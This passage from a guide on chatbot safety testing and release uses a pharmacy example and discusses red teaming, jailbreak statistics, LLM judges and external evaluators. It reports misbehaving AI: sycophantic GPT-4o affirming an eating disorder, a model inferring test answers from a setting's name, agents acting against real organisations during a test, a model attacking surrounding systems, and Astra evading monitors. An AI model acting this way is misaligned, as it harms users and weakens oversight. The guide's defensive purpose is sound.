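People use general chatbots as companions even though they are not sold as such. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, a broad category that includes emotional support. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is much smaller because it covers users of all ages and counts only those who show signs of heightened attachment. When a tester told ChatGPT for Teens that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." The answer was the same as before the launch, despite the new rules.

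OpenAI's own data look more reassuring. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% chat for over three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). But the average is weak evidence about the heaviest users, who are most at risk of dependence. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) adds that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a break reminder stopped within five minutes. Some would have stopped anyway, so measuring the reminder's effect would require a comparison with similar conversations that had none. The institute saw just two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages.

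### Sexual exploitation of children

An application that accepts or generates images also needs safeguards against child sexual abuse material. The older method compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images. It makes few mistakes but can't recognise new images, which AI can produce endlessly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first half of 2025 (Gülen, 2026, *OpenAI’s Child Safety Blueprint targets AI-linked risks to minors*). Developers therefore add classifiers that look for signs of abuse in images nobody has catalogued.

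According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026), OpenAI's April 2026 blueprint calls for better reports to investigators, safeguards inside AI systems, and laws that cover AI-generated images. That November, the company released a classifier, free for vetted organisations, that can indicate whether an image may be AI-generated. This could help investigators work out whether a real child needs rescuing.

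Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the new classifier flags an estimated 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Trained staff should therefore review a flag before anyone closes an account, and send confirmed material to the proper authority, which in the United States is the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

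When people look for such material, ChatGPT also warns them of the consequences, directs them to specialist help, removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeated attempts can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. The warning may reach someone willing to accept help before a child is harmed, but OpenAI has not yet shown how often this happens.

Wrongly flagging a photograph as child abuse material can do lasting damage. In 2022, *The New York Times* reported that Google had closed the account of a San Francisco father who photographed his son's swollen groin for a doctor. Police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account. Parents could easily send a pharmacy's chatbot similar photographs of a rash. The pharmacy can avoid most wrong flags by accepting only images of prescriptions and directing parents with other photographs to a clinician.

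### Privacy and the loss of a listener

All of these measures require a person or software to examine what people write in private. OpenAI puts safety first when it conflicts with teenagers' privacy or freedom, according to *OpenAI balances teen safety, privacy and age prediction in AI*. That priority is reasonable when the danger is immediate, but it doesn't justify storing every sad message. The pharmacy can delete flags that a pharmacist has judged harmless and keep crisis conversations out of marketing and training data.

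The harder objection is that protective measures may discourage the people they are meant to help from speaking openly. Some people write to a chatbot because they fear what a relative or doctor would do, and they may stop if a disclosure could lead to a police visit. In Rottenberg's case, an alert might have brought her help, but she might have told nobody if she had expected one. There is little evidence on which effect is larger.

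This uncertainty matters less for the milder steps. An unnecessary helpline number takes a few seconds to read, and a customer can decline a pharmacist's offer to join the chat. An unwanted ambulance or a call to an abusive parent does far more harm, so these steps need stronger evidence and a human decision. A bare refusal or a suspended account is a poor response at any level of risk, because the user loses a listener and isn't offered another.

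People should also know in advance when a conversation will stop being private. ChatGPT told a simulated 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent's. A teenager who believed this and then learned that a parent had been alerted would have little reason to confide again. The pharmacy can state above the chat window that a pharmacist may read messages about self-harm and will call for help if a life is in danger.

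## Testing safeguards before release

The pharmacy's chatbot now has refund limits, approved leaflets, filters and a crisis panel. Its developers designed these safeguards around the failures they could imagine, so before release they need to find out which other failures can still occur.

### Five kinds of test

A fixed test set is a list of questions and attacks that the team runs on every version of the chatbot. Because the list stays the same, the team can see whether an update made the results better or worse. The list becomes less useful as developers tune their product to it. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because they no longer challenge its recent models. A test can also reveal its answers. In one biology test, the model was asked to pick out working proteins from five candidates without knowing how many worked. OpenAI found that some interim versions had inferred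 the number from a setting whose name included "single_true".

In red teaming, people attack the system to find weaknesses that nobody has listed. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages, attacked GPT-4o before its launch. CDT (2024), an American digital rights nonprofit, recommends including subject experts and teaching testers the common ways around safeguards. The pharmacy would want a pharmacist, a fraud investigator and someone who knows prompt injection. If they find nothing, the result means little unless they record how long they tried and what access they had.

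Automated red teaming uses a model, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, to attack the chatbot. The model can make far more attempts than people can and keeps adapting as the developer adds defences. It probably does best at varying methods its designers already know, so it complements human attackers rather than replacing them.

Regression tests repeat every attack that has succeeded and every error that has occurred. They show whether earlier fixes still work after a change, but they don't test for new attacks.

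Trials with ordinary users find failures that involve no attacker. In the Oxford-led trial of medical advice, the models did far better alone than people did with their help. The other tests would have missed that gap because they do not include ordinary users.

### Testing the finished application

OpenAI ran most of its safety tests of Astra on the model without the surrounding safeguards. A provider needs to know how the model behaves by itself, but the results don't carry over to a product that adds safeguards. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the policy on asking the user first cut unintended outcomes of all kinds from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. A developer could not have predicted either change from the scores without the policy.

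CDT warns that providers' risk assessments and guardrails may not apply to the applications that other companies build. The pharmacy should therefore test a complete copy of its chatbot, including the same instructions, search index, tools, filters and web page. The copy should use invented customers and an empty payment account, because testing can do harm outside the test. *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of publications from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, includes a 2026 report of agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity test. A pharmacy chatbot is much less capable of that, but a refund tool connected to the real bank account would pay out real money during a test.

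The invented customers should look real. Models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use, and an order number like "TEST-001" makes that easy.

### What to count

The simplest measure is the share of attacks that work. It depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose, so it is most useful for comparing versions of a chatbot against the same list. Testers also need to agree beforehand on what counts as working. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. The pharmacy can count an attack as successful if money leaves the account, another customer's data appears, or the customer sees a dose that isn't in the approved passage.

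An attack may get past the safeguards but degrade the model's answers too much for them to be useful. OpenAI measured this for GPT-5.6 Sol by running its best automatically discovered universal jailbreak on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attacker could solve 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI studied the attack closely and used the result to strengthen its defences. The figure then fell to 0%, but this applies only to that one attack.

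Testers can also count the hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This measure suits a system that everyone expects to break eventually, because it still distinguishes a weak defence from a strong one.

The third measure is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1%. OpenAI's broader tests had found improvements in both rates. An average over many subjects can improve even when results in one subject get worse, which matters for the pharmacy because its customers ask mostly about one subject.

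### What the UK AI Security Institute found

UK AISI wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, though the effort required varied widely. Its experts compared two leading models released six months apart. They broke the older model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a method that was already public. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took them more than seven hours and a new method. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

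That progress was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers (Davies, 2025), compares five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Providers have put their strongest defences where the possible harm is greatest. Application developers should therefore not assume the long times apply to their own risks. Requests about overdoses or refund fraud are probably closer to the 10-minute end.

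Buying a more capable model doesn't make a chatbot secure against attack. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Companies' effort on safeguards seemed to matter much more.

The institute found the same pattern when it tested a newer system, GPT-5.6, in 2026. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch, but the institute still expected further attacks to find similar ones. Its testers had advantages over real attackers, including the exact wording of the safety policy and live feedback from the classifiers, so an outsider working alone would need more time.

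A model can resist most attempts to break it and still be vulnerable. Raconteur reports that the institute made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model proved vulnerable, although the harmful behaviours amounted to about 3.4% of attempts.

The institute has also published guidance for developers. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

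1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards. Some block harmful behaviour, some keep attackers out, and some keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders gather or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new attacks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

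A team that runs its tests before stating its requirements can define the requirements as whatever passed. For the pharmacy, the rule "customers may not look at other people's orders" becomes a requirement that testers can directly try to violate: "the safeguards must prevent a logged-in customer from seeing any detail of another account, even if the customer controls everything the model writes".

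### How OpenAI retested Astra

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI combined regression tests with new attacks. It first repeated known jailbreaks and found no significant loss of protection. Cybersecurity jailbreaks from earlier reports no longer led to a working attack on its ExploitBench test, and neither did systematic variations on them. OpenAI also searched for new methods, found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and added countermeasures.

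One measured part of this automated testing used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing, equivalent to running one standard AI chip for about 23 years. That estimate covers only the model under attack, not the models attacking it. The attackers could also read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot.

Four private companies also attacked Astra, with some information about which safeguard had blocked them, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria were demanding, because a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help across the policy and leave the model's ability largely intact. OpenAI's own testers had more access and did find new weaknesses, so the companies' result does not show that there were none.

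### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the pharmacy runs 3,000 representative test conversations and none goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible given the result. This bound is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests, so the chatbot could still fail in about 1,000 of a million conversations.

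The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. The next table applies the same formula to the pharmacy's 40,000 dosage questions a year.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Wrong doses this would allow in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |
| 240,000 | 0.00125%, or 1 in 80,000 | 1 every two years |

The last row is the pharmacy's own limit for doses. If a pharmacist spent two minutes checking each reply, 240,000 tests would take 8,000 hours, more than four years of full-time work. One failure in 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%.

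The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. If the team asks 100 questions 30 times each, it learns a lot about those questions but samples only 100 of the many that customers might ask. For a new question, the upper bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

Attackers can keep trying, which raises their chance of succeeding at least once. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Gray Swan's figure for prompt injections against Astra, 8.5% over 15 attempts, corresponds to about 0.6% per attempt if every scenario is equally hard. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 45%. This is only a rough estimate because, as with jailbreaks, real attempts are not independent.

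### Why attacks are not a sample of customers

Red teams look for the cases most likely to fail. OpenAI built many of its safety tests around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. If a chatbot fails 5% of such tests, that doesn't mean 5% of customers will have a bad experience.

If a chatbot withstands 3,000 known attacks, its chance of failing against the next one could still exceed 0.1%, because the next attacker won't choose at random from the same list. The 0.1% upper bound applies only to new cases from the same source as the tests. Red teaming therefore shows what an attack requires, but estimating how often the chatbot fails in everyday use requires a random sample of everyday questions.

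The pharmacy can draw that sample from past emails, web forms and telephone notes, after removing names. OpenAI does something similar with its coding tool. It had Astra redo more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' work, and a monitoring model flagged roughly half as many serious problems as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users. The pharmacy's sample has the same limitation because people write differently to a chatbot than to a pharmacist, so the pharmacy should replace the old questions with real chatbot conversations as soon as it has some.

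### Can a model mark the test?

Reading thousands of replies is slow, so developers often give the job to another language model. This automated judge reads a written policy and a conversation, then labels the conversation safe or unsafe. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested whether the label depends on the policy's wording.

Researchers took records of AI agents' work from two public collections and had each judge assess them under a standard policy. They then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" or by moving an exception to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewording preserved the meaning in six respects, including how strict the policy was and what it exempted. Because judges can contradict themselves even when the policy stays the same, the researchers also ran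 the original policy three times and subtracted that background inconsistency.

| Judge | Disagreement when nothing changed | Extra verdicts changed by rewording | By moving exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | none | none |

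The four small models are typical of the cheap judges that developers use in bulk. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one large model, showed no effect from rewording beyond its background inconsistency. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts came from clear cases under equivalent policies, but ordinary inconsistency could explain most of those changes. The remedy for such a judge is to run it several times and send split verdicts to a person. Small judges also need to be tested with several wordings of the policy.

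Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the judges' verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the verdicts clearly depended on the policy. A team could therefore raise its pass rate by loosening the judge's instructions, without improving the chatbot. The pharmacy has to keep those instructions constant, along with its pass marks.

A judge's mistakes also weaken the statistics. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 detected 80.6% of the cases in a deliberately difficult cybersecurity test. If the pharmacy's judge caught only 80% of bad replies, 3,000 replies without a flag would leave an upper bound of 0.125% on the rate of bad replies, instead of 0.1%. If the judge also wrongly flagged 2% of good replies, staff would have about 60 flagged replies to read. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many bad replies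 the judge misses.

Many of the pharmacy's tests don't need a judge, because the database records whether a refund went out, and ordinary code can check whether a reply contains another customer's order number.

### A test plan for the pharmacy

The pharmacy enters its pass marks in the dated register before the first test. All the figures are invented.

| Test | Amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
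| Dosage questions from past customers | 24,000 | Right product and patient whenever it answers; at most 30% go to a pharmacist |
| Other questions about medicines | 3,000 | No reply that a pharmacist considers dangerous |
| Attempts to see other people's orders | 500, by chat and by direct tool call | No detail from another account |
| Attempts to get unearned refunds | 40 hours by fraud specialists | No payment outside the limits in the code |
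| Instructions planted in reviews and delivery notes | 200 | Logs show that none reached the model |
| Crisis conversations written by clinicians | 100, with the dangerous question early, midway and late | No fatal amount; helpline shown every time |
| Ordinary harmless questions | 1,000 | At most 10 refused |
| Past failures | All of them | None returns |
| Trial with customers, including carers | 60 people | Nobody leaves with a wrong dose in mind |

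The dosage test needs fewer than 240,000 cases because the model doesn't write the doses. They come from a finite set of approved passages, so the team can check that the code shows every passage for the right product and age group. Sampling is needed only to test whether the model misidentifies the product or the patient. After 24,000 tests with no such mistakes, the upper bound on their rate is 1 in 8,000. If parents notice nine out of ten of these mistakes when the chatbot asks them to confirm, the rate of wrong doses is at most about 1 in 80,000.

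That calculation depends on how often parents notice mistakes. The customer trial should include some deliberate mistakes to measure this, with a member of staff present to correct them afterwards. Sixty participants will give only a rough estimate, and if parents catch only half the mistakes, the pharmacy will need five times as many identification tests. If the trial produces no wrong doses of any kind, the upper bound on their overall rate will still be 5%. The trial is mainly useful for showing the team how customers misread the screen.

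The mark for harmless questions allows for chance variation. If the true rate of wrong refusals is 0.5%, the team should expect about five in 1,000, and more than ten would be unusual. The refund test doesn't count a customer who lies about one £30 parcel, because the pharmacy has already accepted that the code can't detect this.

Even if the pass marks are fixed in advance, a team can get a misleading pass by repeating a test until the chatbot passes. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a run. Over ten fresh runs, the chance that at least one has no failures is 40%. The plan should therefore allow a rerun only after a real change to the chatbot, and the team should record every run. The team should also keep a third of the questions away from the people who build the chatbot, so that they can't tune it to the whole test.

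### Proof of safety or the price of an attack

Testing reveals failures but never proves that none remain, which is the standard objection to it. The UK institute's record supports this objection, since its experts broke every system they tried, including systems that developers had tested at great expense. Passing many tests can also make managers overconfident.

Testing shows how much effort an attack takes and lets developers block the easiest ones. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes how a developer could use these results. Red teams estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer then uses a risk model to estimate how many people would give up or be slowed down by that much effort. The developer keeps measuring after release and responds if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

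This works well for refund fraud. Under the pharmacy's rules, a dishonest customer can recover only the price of a recent order, about £30 on average. That might justify ten minutes' work, but it would not justify seven hours of expert work. It works less well against someone who wants to cause a catastrophe, because to them seven hours is less than a day's work.

The expert time needed to jailbreak a chatbot can also fall sharply once someone posts a working method online, because others only have to copy it. Automation has the same effect. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Any estimate in expert hours should therefore be dated, and the pharmacy should repeat its red teaming when a new method becomes public.

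The objection is strongest for wrong doses. There is no attacker to deter, so only the failure rate matters, and sampling can never bring its upper bound to zero. The mother asking about paracetamol suffers no consequence of a wrong answer until her child has swallowed the medicine. The pharmacy can reduce what it has to sample, as it did by having code display the approved passages, and it can keep counting errors in real conversations after release.

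## Deciding on release and preparing to respond to incidents

After testing a chatbot, someone must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release, and that person often wants the product to launch. Developers can reduce this conflict of interest with a release gate, a decision point with rules fixed in advance about who gathers the evidence, who can refuse the release, and which results stop the launch.

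### Who can refuse

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice. If OpenAI accepts a model's residual risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

The advisers in this arrangement have no veto. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes a different check. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. The directors therefore cannot count profit as a reason to launch, but they still interpret the mission.

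The pharmacy can use a stricter rule because it has fewer decisions to make. Its product manager collects the test results, and the owner of each entry in the risk register signs for it. The chief pharmacist can refuse any feature that affects medicines, and the head of payments can refuse any that affects refunds. The managing director can postpone a launch but can't overrule either refusal.

The team also decides beforehand what each bad test result will block. A reply containing another customer's data blocks the whole launch, while a reply that mistakes one medicine for another blocks only the dosage feature.

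### A safety case for dosage answers

A safety case is an explicit argument that a chatbot's risk is acceptable, which a list of passed tests doesn't show. It starts with a claim, breaks it into premises that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each premise. In an invented example, a pharmacy claims that its chatbot's dosage answers will poison somebody no more than once in 100 years on average.

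| Premise | Evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model never writes a dose; code displays an approved passage | Code review; no other doses in 24,000 test replies | The model adds "a little more is fine" |
| Every passage has the right product, strength and age group | Two pharmacists checked them all | Both overlooked an error |
| The chatbot mistakes the product or patient in at most 1 of 8,000 answers | No such mistake in 24,000 tests | Real customers word their questions differently |
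| Parents notice nine in ten of those mistakes (weakest premise) | 54 of 60 people noticed a deliberate mistake in the trial | Tired parents confirm without reading |
| One wrong dose in 50 poisons somebody | The chief pharmacist's estimate | Parents repeat the wrong dose all day |

Even if the chatbot answered all 40,000 dosage questions a year and passed none to a pharmacist, it would make at most five mistakes a year, and parents would miss one in ten of them. Parents would therefore give at most one wrong dose every two years. One in 50 wrong doses poisons somebody, so there would be at most 0.01 poisonings a year.

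The premise about parents is the weakest because people in a trial know that someone is watching them. Even without this problem, a result of 54 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of about 80% to 95%. If parents at home notice only half the mistakes, the chatbot would cause one poisoning every 20 years. The estimate of how many wrong doses cause poisoning is also uncertain, but the pharmacy can check it against poison centre records. No comparable records exist of how parents read a confirmation screen in the middle of the night. The pharmacy could strengthen the premise by having parents retype the child's age instead of tapping "yes".

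A reviewer tests the case by looking for ways each premise could be false, and then for a route to harm that none of the premises covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a professional example. METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. It found the evidence generally clear but wanted further analysis in some places. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising such reviews around specific claims that outsiders try to verify or falsify.

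In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this method is ready for the risk of losing control of AI. She argues that companies seldom make claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. The method suits the pharmacy better, because a pharmacist can say whether a displayed dose is right, but the pharmacy's figure of 0.01 is only as reliable as the numbers multiplied to produce it.

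Following OpenAI's practice, the pharmacy also records that the case will lapse if the provider changes the model, anyone edits a leaflet, or the number of dosage questions doubles.

### Why OpenAI shipped a flattering model

OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and memory, but it also made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

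Before launch, OpenAI used fixed test sets to check the update's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, OpenAI compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage of a small group trying the new version with those of other users. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy.

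Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model. Some worried about its changed tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the model because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on such a test even if it served them badly. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),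 mentioned little more than an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) found that explanation thin but compared the longer account to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because a hasty switch could have caused new faults.

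OpenAI then changed its rules:

- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

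The first rule fixes the actual error, but it could let any vague unease delay a release indefinitely. The pharmacy can instead have an expert's objection delay the launch by one week, during which the team turns the objection into a test. The objection "slightly off" might have become a test of 50 conversations in which a user proposes a terrible plan and asks for encouragement.

### Astra's slower release

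OpenAI knew about Astra's main danger before release, and its own framework required safeguards against it. The company released the model on 3 September 2026, 27 days after announcing that Astra might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. In the meantime, after its two-week training pause, OpenAI held back larger training runs for future versions until their environment met new security requirements. It restarted the main run on 28 August.

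OpenAI also limited who could use some of Astra's abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could have it review code for security but not create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak, its programme for trusted users. Vetting users makes sense when defenders and attackers could make identically worded requests. However, the safeguard then depends on identity checks, and honest defenders outside the programme have to wait.

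OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would probably cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged they would prevent some legitimate security work. Starting too strict is reasonable here because OpenAI can loosen a filter later but can't undo the harm from an exploit that someone has already used.

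OpenAI released Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. One reason for the release was that Astra broke fewer security restrictions in other tests. In one set modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

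Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. This caution applies to the zero in the Hugging Face test and would have been useful to readers on launch day.

### Stages with stop conditions

In a staged release, the developer opens the chatbot to a few people and widens access as evidence comes in. The developer needs to write stop conditions for each stage in advance, so that if one is met, the feature is closed without waiting for a meeting. The pharmacy plans four stages.

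| Who can use it | For how long | Dosage answers | Monthly refund losses that stop refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, with invented orders | 2 weeks | Test questions only | Any payment |
| 5% of customers | 4 weeks | About 110 | £100 |
| 25% of customers | 8 weeks | About 1,080 | £500 |
| Everyone | Indefinitely | About 540 a week | £2,000 |

The dosage figures assume that the chatbot answers 28,000 of the year's 40,000 dosage questions and passes the other 12,000 to a pharmacist. One wrong dose at any stage closes the dosage feature. The refund limits grow with the number of customers, because losses of £2,000 a month from 5% of customers would become £40,000 a month from all of them. The pharmacy should choose the first customers at random by account rather than ask for volunteers, who would probably be more confident with computers than the carers and older people who later use the chatbot.

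The early stages are too small to confirm a very low error rate. After 110 dosage answers without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still almost 3%. The early stages are useful because they can reveal unexpected problems while few people are exposed, and because a pharmacist can read every dosage conversation, about four a day at first and then 19.

Each stage of a release also has to last longer than a problem takes to appear. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update to all users within two days and recognised the problem two days later, so nearly all the evidence arrived when it was too late to stop the rollout partway.

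### Outside assessors

A company that judges its own safety case can overlook flaws that an outsider would notice. Until recently, outside testers mostly received a finished model shortly before release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's concern that it had limited time to test OpenAI's o3. More time just before release would not solve every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

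Both companies have since let assessors work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic says it is doing this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, as some of the information would help malicious people or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that the company has no veto over their conclusions.

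The power to redact matters a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. That is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR has seen the evidence and can say which conclusions depend on the redacted parts.

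OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and OpenAI intends to have it assess the monitoring as well.
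- Transluce spends six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire studies the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's terms. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is sensible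 for a flaw that criminals could exploit, provided it has a limit.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but critics say the programme falls short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

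The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept its promise. An assessor who can speak only to approved colleagues is less likely to hear about a problem that management doesn't know of or would prefer to keep quiet. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics but welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Apollo Research adds that such assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

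The pharmacy can hire an outside pharmacist and a security tester for a few days each. Their contracts should let them read the unedited test records, question any staff member and report directly to the owners. Their fees should not depend on the result.

### What must exist on launch day

The pharmacy needs eight things in place before customers start using the chatbot. It rehearses each one, because an untested off switch, for example, may not work.

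| Item | At the pharmacy | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Messages, passages shown, tool calls and software versions; deleted after 90 days | Reconstruct a test conversation from the logs alone |
| Alerts | Refund totals, crisis flags, a sudden rise in blocked messages | Set off each alert |
| Reporting channel | A button under every reply; reports about medicines ring a phone | Send a report at 3 a.m. |
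| People on call | A named pharmacist and a named engineer each week | Ring both without warning |
| Off switches | One each for doses, orders and refunds, and one for the whole chatbot | Use each and read the page customers then see |
| Previous version | Model, instructions, documents and code, saved together | Restore it within 30 minutes |
| Jailbreak procedure | Reproduce the attack, limit the affected tool, search the logs for earlier uses, repair and retest | Practise with a published attack |
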